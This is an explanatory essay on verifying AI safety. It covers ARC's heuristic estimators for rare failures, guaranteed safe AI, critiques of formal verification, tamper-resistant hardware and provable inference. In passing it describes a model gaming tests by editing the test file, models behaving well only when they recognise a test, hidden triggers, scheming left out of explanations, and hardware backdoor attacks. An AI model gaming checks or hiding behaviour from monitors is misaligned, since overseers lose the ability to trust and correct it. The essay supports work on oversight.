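A small verified program can keep a drone below 100 metres, but a network still has to recognise the people underneath, and nobody has a proof about that network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the first compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever cover large networks. It hopes to get much of the benefit from heuristic arguments instead, which estimate a quantity from a system's structure. They treat parts of the system as independent until someone finds a dependence, and then the estimate changes.

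### Independent until shown otherwise

Take two bits, *X* and *Y*, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Their product is 1 only if both are 1. Without any information about how they are related, a reasonable estimate of the average product is

E[*XY*] ≈ E[*X*] × E[*Y*] = ½ × ½ = ¼

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call this step the presumption of independence. If someone then shows that *Y* always equals *X*, the product equals *X*, so the estimate rises to ½. If they instead show that *Y* always equals 1 − *X*, the estimate falls to 0. A proof that used only the fairness of the two bits could show only that the average lies between 0 and ½.

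Mathematicians often use probabilistic arguments about prime numbers. A number near *N* has a chance of about 1/ln *N* of being prime, so *x* and *x* + 2 should both be prime with a chance of about 1/(ln *N*)². This predicts infinitely many such pairs. Accounting for known dependences, such as the fact that *x* + 2 is odd whenever *x* is, raises the estimated number of pairs by about 30% but doesn't change the conclusion. The same argument also predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many prime pairs *x* and *x* + 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in a heuristic argument don't include the chance that a new consideration will overturn it.

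Researchers at ARC would like a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes in a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. Its guesses should be consistent with each other and with anything proved, and irrelevant arguments should not change them. In 2022 the researchers knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted, and they thought any fully precise one would also accept spurious arguments. Heuristic arguments therefore had no counterpart to the small proof checker that makes it safe to accept a proof from an untrusted author. ARC has since concentrated on estimators for particular kinds of network.

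### Passing means and covariances through a layer

The same reasoning can follow a signal through a network without running the network on any input. Suppose the inputs *x* have means *μ* and a table of covariances *Σ*. A covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and it is zero if they are independent. The first step in a layer, *z* = *Wx*, produces numbers with means *Wμ* and covariances *WΣWᵀ*, and these values are exact. The ReLU step is harder, so the method treats each *z* as if it followed a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and uses standard formulas for the output.

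Consider two neurons whose inputs, *z*₁ and *z*₂, have mean 0 and variance 1. After ReLU, their activations *a*₁ and *a*₂ each have a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. A neuron in the next layer computes *y* = ReLU(*a*₁ − *a*₂). If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are independent, their variances add up, so the difference has a variance of

0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68

A bell curve with mean 0 and variance *v* has an average of √(*v*/2π) after ReLU, so the estimate for *y* is 0.33. Now suppose the weights reveal that both neurons read the same inputs in the same way, so that *z*₁ = *z*₂. The covariance of *a*₁ and *a*₂ is then 0.34, and the variance of the difference becomes

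0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.34 = 0

The estimate for *y* drops to 0, which is correct because *a*₁ and *a*₂ always cancel. As with the two bits, finding one dependence changed the estimate.

Means and covariances don't capture everything. If the two neurons really are independent, the true average of *y* is 0.28, not the estimated 0.33, because the difference between two ReLU outputs doesn't follow a bell curve. More accurate versions also track the third and higher cumulants, which describe how a set of numbers departs from a bell curve. The first cumulants are the means and the second are the covariances.

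### Rare outputs and unusual reasons

ARC wants such estimates mainly to find the chance of a harmful output that is too rare to show up in testing. Let *M* be a model, *D* a distribution over inputs, and *C* a program that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. ARC wants to estimate the probability that *C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1 when *x* is drawn from *D*.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose *C* returns 1 only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Finding that by testing would take about 10^18 runs, but estimating the three chances separately takes about three million runs. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate, so it could learn to avoid a failure that had never happened in training. Meanwhile, an automated adversary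 would search for input distributions that raised the estimate.

ARC also hopes to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose a model's programs pass their tests during training because the programs work, but later the model passes a test by editing the test file. The score is just as good, but the explanation of the earlier successes doesn't account for this one. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Mark Xu of ARC discussed the hope that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would make it possible to define such anomalies mathematically. But in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and that it is mostly "on the back burner". The experiments so far are about rare outputs.

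### Experiments on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random strings of several kinds, such as hexadecimal characters, pieces of Python code and English words, choosing each token independently. For each model and kind of string, they picked up to 256 tokens that the model ranks first as the next token with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) strings. Each method could use only about 2^16 (65,536) runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always miss the target token and estimate its probability as zero.

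Two of the methods search for strings that produce the target token by sampling from a new distribution *q*, which favours such strings, instead of the original distribution *p*. To correct for the change, they weight each success by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so a successful string that is 1,000 times more common under *q* than under *p* counts as a thousandth of a success. One method adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole strings, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

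The method based on the presumption of independence works even if none of the sampled strings produces the target token. It records the model's final activations on 65,536 strings and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and one containing everything else. The parts are uncorrelated, and the method treats them as fully independent, so it can combine the first part from any string with the second part from any other. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and sorting lets the method count how many would produce the token without checking each one. The fourth method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

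If the true chance is *p* and the estimate is *q*, the error score is *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1. An estimate scores 0 if it is perfect, 1.4 if it is ten times too high, and 6.7 if it is ten times too low. The average scores over the eight kinds of string were as follows.

| Method tested by Wu and Hilton | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens (no better than sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
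| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Presumption of independence | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, whole strings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Presuming independence worked better than a single guess, but its advantage shrank in the larger models, and both search methods did better on average. Extra runs improved it only up to a point, and it remained worse than searching. Wu and Hilton conclude that the problem was the assumption itself, since two parts of an activation can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

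Even these scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would work for an auditor, because the researchers first fitted a correction curve to each method's estimates using true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) criticises this correction, and estimates the probability of a rare event by multiplying the conditional probabilities of a series of less rare steps. The behaviour in Wu and Hilton's experiment is also much simpler than a harmful plan, which would involve many tokens and perhaps actions in the outside world.

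ARC kept working on methods that don't search because searching can fail completely. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but if we treat the output bits as independent coin flips, we can immediately estimate the chance that a random input gives that output as 2^−256. If a model misbehaved only after seeing a certain scrambled code, any search for the trigger would fail in the same way.

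### Matching sampling at equal cost

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete aim, to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same computation. If the output has variance *V*, the average of *N* random runs has an expected squared error of *V*/*N*. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every kind of network has a "mechanistic" estimator that does at least as well in the time *N* runs take, if given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and no person needs to understand it. So that the explanation can't simply contain the answer, ARC judges the estimator by its average error over many random questions about the network.

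ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that unexamined behaviour will resemble examined behaviour. Suppose a network takes *n* bits as input, a first analysis suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on each of the hundred inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^*n* unless it had an explanation of why the other inputs should also give 1. This makes sense for a model that might behave well only when it recognises a test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

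The clearest success is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary layers of neurons with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. They pass cumulants from layer to layer, as in the example above, up to a chosen order *K*. For a network with *n* neurons per layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^*K*, so the estimates are more accurate for wider networks. To reach a typical error of *ε*, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*², while their best method takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*². They proved this for a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and values of *ε* small enough relative to the width.

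In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind sampling when *K* reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In its summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC says the methods often take longer than sampling in practice because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware.

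The team also estimated the probability that an output of a four-layer network exceeds a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, the method had a typical error below 30% for probabilities as low as one in 570,000. It outperformed every alternative until the probabilities were close to one in 57 million. This is the most direct evidence that analysing weights can reveal rare events that sampling would miss, although the events were arbitrary and the networks did nothing useful.

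| System | Has a mechanistic estimator matched sampling? |
|---|---|
| Random half-spaces, random logic formulas and random matrices of 1s and −1s | Yes, for the particular quantities ARC studied |
| Wide networks with random weights and few layers | Yes, by proof and experiment |
| Very deep or narrow networks with random weights | Not known |
| Networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer | Partly, according to ARC in 2025 |
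| Fully trained networks, including language models | No |

Training is the main obstacle. In a wide random network, low-order cumulants describe the activations well, but training can make a few particular high-order ones important, and there are far too many to track. ARC suspects that an estimator would need "advice" about which ones to follow, updated at every training step. It compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder. Even tiny trained networks are difficult to explain fully, and ARC offers *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as a challenging test for anyone who hopes to do so. ARC has also launched a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its estimates for random networks.

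Matching sampling is also a weak standard for very rare events. If an event has probability *p*, the expected squared error from *N* runs is about *p*/*N*, while always guessing zero has a squared error of *p*². For a probability of one in a billion and a million runs, these are 10^−15 and 10^−18, so always guessing zero has a thousandth of the error of sampling. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates the problem with a lock that opens on only one combination. ARC answers that an estimator able to match sampling on every network should do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. The high-threshold experiment is more informative than the general standard because it measured errors relative to the probabilities themselves.

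### Could a missed dependence hide the failure?

A heuristic estimate can be badly wrong if its author overlooked one important dependence, while a proved bound holds regardless. But someone making the estimate can assume that small errors mostly cancel, which avoids the compounding worst-case errors that ruin compact proofs.

ARC's theorem about random networks supports a kind of probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the average squared error over random networks is 0.001². Then no more than 1% of those networks can have an error above 0.01, since otherwise the average would be higher. But this guarantee is about a population of random networks, and a developer has a single network whose weights were trained to produce particular behavior. To apply the theorem this way, the developer would need to describe a population of which the trained network is a typical member, and nobody yet knows how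 to do that for a useful model.

For rare failures, a missed dependence can matter more than everything the estimate includes. Suppose the three conditions each hold for one input in a million, but one input in a million contains a phrase that makes all three hold together. Measuring each condition separately would not reveal the dependence, because their individual rates are unchanged. But the chance of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the 10^−18 calculated by assuming independence.

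Christiano and colleagues describe a similar failure with 15 balls on a frictionless pool table, all starting on the left half and moving in random directions. If the balls move independently, any tendency to stay on the left decays exponentially. But assuming independence ignores the small chance that all the balls are moving almost exactly parallel to the centre line, far enough apart never to collide. After a long time *t*, this case accounts for most of the remaining tendency, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/*t*^15.

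Training a model to lower the estimate would add to the danger, because training could succeed either by making the failure rarer or by changing the weights so that the estimate missed it. Someone could also make a heuristic estimate worse by choosing which true facts to present, though this cannot make a valid proof false. For example, suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each 1 or −1 and the estimate of their sum is 0. If the true values are 1, −1 and −1, a valid proof that *A* is 1 raises the estimate to 1, further from the true sum of −1.

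ARC's researchers reply that behaviour which a heuristic argument makes extremely improbable always has a structural reason, which a better argument can take into account. They call this the no-coincidence principle. In the example of the three conditions, some part of the network has to detect the phrase and connect it to all three, and a full explanation would include that part. The principle is plausible, but it implies only that a correction exists, and a guarantee would require knowing that nobody had missed one.

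Finding the reason in a finished network might be impossible. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals no more than running it does. If weights could hide an algorithm this way, analyzing them would not help. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each new structure as it forms. It hopes this would take about as much computation as training itself.

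The estimator would then have to use that record without checking it. ARC argues that the explanation need not be verifiable, because the kind of solution it seeks would come with a proof that the estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training. Making the explanations verifiable would multiply the estimator's running time by roughly the number of weights in the network, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. ARC's plan therefore gives up an important advantage of formal proof, which is that a user can check the result without trusting the process that produced it.

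*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a problem that would remain even if the record were honest. An explanation of limited length has to leave things out, and the natural choice is to keep whatever accounts for the model's performance. But a hidden tendency to scheme might contribute nothing to performance during training, so the explanation could omit it. The explanation has to cover scheming without covering every other detail that doesn't affect performance. In a 2026 reply, someone who had returned to ARC says that ARC now has much clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

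Defenders of the programme also say that the alternative may be no guarantee. Christiano and colleagues write that proving an independence estimate accurate for a large physical system would in effect require proving that life rarely evolves there, because living things would create the kind of coordination that the estimate ignores. If large networks are similarly hard to prove things about, an estimate that improves as people find more structure could still be better than testing alone. Even a rough estimate would be useful if it showed a high risk of failure, because developers would know where to look. A low estimate is harder to use, since the model could be safe or the argument could have missed something.

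In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who has returned to ARC as executive director, describes the programme as two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that explaining what a network has learned is not much harder than training the network to learn it. Nobody can yet work out from GPT-5.6's weights how often it solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, though anyone can measure the rate. Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

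## What would have to be specified, and what does a proof leave out?

ARC's estimates of rare failures depend on a program, *C*, that decides whether an output is catastrophic. A proof depends on a specification in the same way. Some specifications take a few lines, but nobody knows how to write the ones that matter most. Even a good specification describes a mathematical object, and someone still has to show that this object matches the running machine and the world around it.

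### Properties that fit in a formula

So far, researchers have mostly proved properties of events inside a computer that are easy to define, such as a program crashing or a session opening without a valid password. Accuracy is also easy to define when a formula gives the right answer, as it does for the largest of four numbers. But no formula picks out the photographs that show a cat, so people who verify image classifiers usually prove instead that a label stays the same when the pixels change slightly. Such a proof doesn't show whether the label was right.

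Honesty and harm are much harder to define. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so a robust specification would need a very detailed description of it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. A rule against lying would require the same. "Harm" is also vague, since people disagree about borderline cases.

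Interpretability could supply a stand-in for belief. "The model never makes a statement that a given lie-detecting probe scores above 0.5" is a precise specification, and someone might prove it for a small enough network. But the theorem would only be about the probe's scores, so a model that lied in a way the probe missed would still satisfy it, and training a model to satisfy it could encourage such lies. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues regard as a general problem for specifications. A measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop tracking it once a system optimises for the measure.

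A specification can also fail when every term in it is clear. The developer of an insulin pump might prove that it never delivers more than 40 units in a calendar day. The pump could still deliver 40 units at 11.59 p.m. and another 40 at 12.01 a.m., which could kill the patient. Changing "a calendar day" to "any period of 24 hours" would prevent this. But 40 units at once could also be fatal, and a safe dose depends on the patient's blood sugar, recent meals and sensitivity to insulin. A better specification has to refer to the patient's body, which is not part of the program.

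Asking an AI to write the specification can introduce new mistakes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which a tool had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45. The tool declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. Because the theorem's assumption is never true, anything follows from it, including the wrong answer. In another study the paper cites, an AI agent's Lean versions of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but kept the original meaning only 60.5% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, though readers can check the algebra themselves.

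### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, propose a framework called guaranteed safe AI, which aims to provide guarantees about what happens outside the computer. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model. "Verifier" has a wider meaning here than in "neural network verifier", because it may produce a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation.

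A much simplified insulin pump shows how the parts fit together. Let *G* be the patient's blood sugar in millimoles per litre and *u* the dose. The world model is

*G′* = *G* − *su* + *m*

where *G′* is the next reading, *s* is the patient's sensitivity to insulin, which lies between 1 and 3, and *m* is the sugar from food, which is never negative. The specification is that blood sugar never falls below 4. Suppose the pump always gives *u* = (*G* − 4)/3. Then

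*G′* ≥ *G* − 3*u* = 4

so a patient who starts at 4 or above stays there. The proof doesn't predict the patient's meals or exact sensitivity, because it covers every value the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in this way. The world model specifies a set of things a person might do, and the verifier has to establish safety for all of them.

A real patient may not fit the model. Exercise lowers blood sugar without any insulin, and insulin acts over hours, so the effects of several doses add up. A patient with a sensitivity of 4 and a reading of 10 would get two units and drop to 2, which is dangerously low. The theorem would still be valid, but it would not apply to this patient.

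The framework can allow for such errors if someone can limit how often they occur. If the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a specification proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*

A pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. With *ε* at one in 100,000, the guarantee for a whole year is only 35%. Raising it to 99% requires an *ε* of about one in ten million. The true risk may be much lower, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But the value of *ε* has to come from evidence about patients, not from a proof.

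Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. These are some of the steps on their scales.

| Part | A weak version | An intermediate version | The strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
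| Specification | Judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | A sound upper bound on the chance of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The framework doesn't require anyone to understand the AI, as long as the verifier can show that its outputs meet the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with extracting a readable program from a network and proving the program safe. They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, so modelling the world may be easier than understanding the AI, though they consider this an empirical question. Chess is a favourable example because its rules describe the game completely. A chatbot's world includes everyone who reads its answers, and modelling those people could be harder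 than understanding the chatbot.

They also want deployed systems to watch for signs that the world model is wrong. If a self-driving car encounters conditions that its model excludes, a backup system should take over, because switching off the controller of a moving car would not be safe. The backup would meet a smaller set of safety requirements and rely on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

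### What became of Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, around this approach, with David Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety.

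ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In 2025 it cancelled a competition to choose a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. Nora Ammann, who has replaced him as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for specialised AI went to the programme's tools for modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

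ARIA then abandoned a second round of funding for physical applications, such as managing supply chains, though existing projects could run to their scheduled end. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI than a general chat service. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In 2026 ARIA invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. It now reviews applications every quarter and expects to fund a few projects.

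ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so the change is not evidence that the framework fails. But the programme has moved towards properties of software, which are easier to specify, and no longer directly tests whether a gatekeeper could make general-purpose AI safe. Ammann expects people's trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. Part of the programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and cases a specification gets wrong.

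### Does a missing proof mean there is a flaw?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only provable safety is enough. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem (not his more famous incompleteness theorems), by which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Even the largest computer has only finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way.

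For a finite system whose rules are fully written down, the conclusion is correct, and it doesn't even need Gödel. Take an airlock with an inner and an outer door that must never both be open. The controller opens a door only when both are closed, and it can close a door at any time. Starting with both doors closed, the airlock can reach three states:

- both doors closed
- only the inner door open
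- only the outer door open

Every permitted step from a state on this list leads to another state on the list, and "both doors open" is not on it, which proves that the doors are never both open. If a bug let the outer door open while the inner one was open, the list would include that unsafe state, and the steps leading to it would be the violation. Checking any finite system this way must end in either a proof or a violation.

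However, the list can be impossibly long. A system with one kilobyte of memory can have up to 2^8,192, or about 10^2,466, states. Much shorter proofs often exist, such as the proof that covers binary addition for numbers of any length, but the completeness theorem doesn't guarantee one. Most complexity theorists believe that some true statements about finite systems have no reasonably short proof in any proof system where proofs are quick to check. A safety property could therefore be true, leaving attackers no violation to find, even though all its proofs are too long to write down.

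Some violations are also useless to an attacker. An outsider could get past a login by guessing the secret key, so the claim that no outsider could ever get in is false. But with a random 256-bit key, someone who made a trillion guesses a second for a billion years would have less than one chance in 10^48 of succeeding. Tegmark and Omohundro could reasonably reply that a proof should bound the probability of a break-in instead of ruling it out. For most practical cryptography, though, such proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and nobody has proved that they are.

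The theorem also can't show whether the axioms describe the real airlock. If they leave out a steel bar that stops both doors from opening together, the property can't be proved for the buggy controller, even though nobody could violate it. Assuming a constraint that the real airlock lacks is more dangerous. If the axioms state that the doors move only when the controller moves them, the correct controller is provably safe, but someone with a crowbar can still open the second door.

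The argument gives a good reason to build important systems so that short proofs exist, because without such proofs nobody can be sure that a clever adversary won't find a violation the designers missed. It doesn't show that every unproved system has an exploitable flaw.

### Bodies, minds and missing data

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the gap between axioms and reality will prevent anyone from guaranteeing safety against the most serious AI threats, at least in the near term. His example of successful verification is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites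 an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

Biology is harder to model than a landing. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that synthesise DNA to operate only with a proof of safety. Dickson replies that precisely predicting what a new virus will do to a person would take a physical simulation of the virus and the whole body over years. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

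Even a perfect simulator would need accurate data to start from. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that level of detail, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on the state of human cells. They suggest inferring the missing facts from observations and allowing cautiously for uncertainty, but they don't explain how to do this for a human body.

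For misinformation, it isn't clear what to model. A chatbot's answer might end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger, so its developers can't know whom it will influence. A genuine photograph can also mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models and data. The enormous proofs that AI wrote in 2026 are consistent with that view, but they don't answer his objection, because they concern software whose behaviour is already defined. He also doubted that adding many expert-level AI systems would be enough, since human experts had already spent millions of hours on these modelling problems.

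Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. They also argue that if AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might try. An AI's knowledge of the world could also be accurate enough for planning but stored in a form that nobody can audit.

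### Narrower guarantees

Much of the dispute is about how ambitious the specification should be. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that one can prove something useful about a DNA synthesiser without simulating a body. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification for such a machine could require it to refuse any order that matches a sequence on a fixed list. Proving this takes only reasoning about how a program compares strings of letters. But biologists would have to decide what belongs on the list, and the machine could still accept an order for a dangerous sequence that wasn't on it.

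The commenter is right that this is achievable, but Dalrymple and colleagues also make the stronger claim that Dickson discusses. They describe an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Verifying this would require the biological knowledge that Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds say is missing.

Other narrow specifications concern AI hardware. A chip could be built to work only in a certain place or for a limited time, or to shut down on a remote command. These properties are much easier to define than harm, and each could limit the damage from an AI that nobody understands.

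Guarantees can also apply to individual answers. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes "proof-carrying output", in which an AI returns each answer with a proof that a machine can check, such as a proof that a schedule has no clashes. The method works only where someone can define a correct answer, which excludes most advice. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety and would be uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI.

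### Hardware that runs only proved code

A proof about a program offers no protection if people can run a different program. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose provably compliant hardware, chips that would run only code that comes with a proof that it meets a required specification. The same rule could control drones, laboratory equipment and the factories that make the chips. Someone who stole an AI's weights would then also need hardware without these restrictions to run them.

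This shifts much of the trust to the hardware, which attackers can tamper with. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the underlying machine. In one kind of attack, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip, although no instruction wrote to them. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone adds a hidden capacitor to a chip's design. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. A proof about the intended circuit would not cover the altered chip.

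Tegmark and Omohundro propose detecting tampering and making it pointless. Sensors would monitor temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. If the readings suggested an attack, the device would erase its cryptographic keys or disable itself. They acknowledge that an attacker could trigger this response to disable a device, and that enough energy will destroy any hardware. A proof could at best show that the device detects every attack within a stated model. In 2023 they listed the theory needed for such proofs as an open research problem, including how to bound the errors made by treating a physical device as a computation.

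Existing hardware offers a weaker protection called attestation. A processor measures the software loaded on it and signs the result, so someone elsewhere can confirm that the processor is running the expected program. *AViD Workshop 2026* calls this a practical way to show that nobody has tampered with the code running on AI chips. Anthropic has outlined a system in which a keyserver determines whether a computing environment can be trusted, and suggests that a future version might require a safety classifier's signature before a model runs. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it has any particular property, and users have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

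### Is the model in the proof the one that answers?

Dickson's final objection is that even a valid proof may not describe the machine in use. A buyer can't easily confirm that every transistor matches the design, and Dickson saw no way to check a chatbot accessed over the internet.

Ordinary software has a version of this problem when an AI writes a mathematical description of a program and proves something about the description. Tolmach and Klaus report a test in which researchers asked Claude to describe how a database called etcd keeps its copies in agreement. The description passed every check, but it was essentially of the textbook method and had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored almost 100% for syntax and about 46% for matching the real code. One remedy is to translate the code mechanically by fixed rules. Another is to prove the theorem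 about the compiled program itself, as the teams that verified xv6 and libsignal did.

For a neural network, someone has to show that each response came from the weights the proof covers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system its researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and elsewhere. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one model without revealing the model. For each response, it also produces a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly, which can keep some of the computation's inputs secret. Anyone can check the zkSNARK against the commitment. If it is valid, the response came from the committed model, not a cheaper substitute or a version altered by an attacker.

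*Sable* (2026), which presents another such system, expresses the claim as

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *y* is the response, *W* the committed weights, *x* the prompt and *r* a random seed that the provider did not choose. The seed matters because language models choose words partly at random. A provider that could choose it might try thousands of seeds and send whichever response it preferred, and every step of the computation would still be correct.

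The equation contains no safety property, so a model trained to deceive would produce deceptive answers with valid proofs. Guaranteeing that a response is safe would also require a theorem that the network with weights *W* behaves safely on all the inputs in question, and nobody has one for a large language model. Provable inference is still useful because it can confirm that the model answering the public is the one that auditors examined.

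Rounding complicates even this limited claim, because a network's output can depend on the order of the calculations. In a common number format, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Such differences are usually tiny in a language model, but they can change which word it outputs, and then every later word may change too. The order often depends on how many users' requests the hardware is processing together.

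*FlashProve-Next* (2026) deals with this by allowing a tolerance. It aims to prove that a response came from a computation consistent with the committed weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing tokens. A small fraction of the calculations may fall outside the expected rounding error, and a small fraction of the tokens may break the rule, as long as both stay below public limits. If the limit for tokens were 0.1%, a response of 2,000 tokens could contain one that breaks the rule. One token can change "safe" to "unsafe", so a theorem about the model would not automatically cover every response that passed.

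The proofs also have a large overhead, which Pogorelec (2026) puts at 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. If cost rises by the same factor, proving a random 1% of responses would add 70% to 95% to the bill. By the rule of three, about 3,000 such checks would give a 95% chance of detecting an attacker who altered one response in 1,000. But at a 1% sampling rate, an attacker who altered only one response would go undetected 99% of the time.

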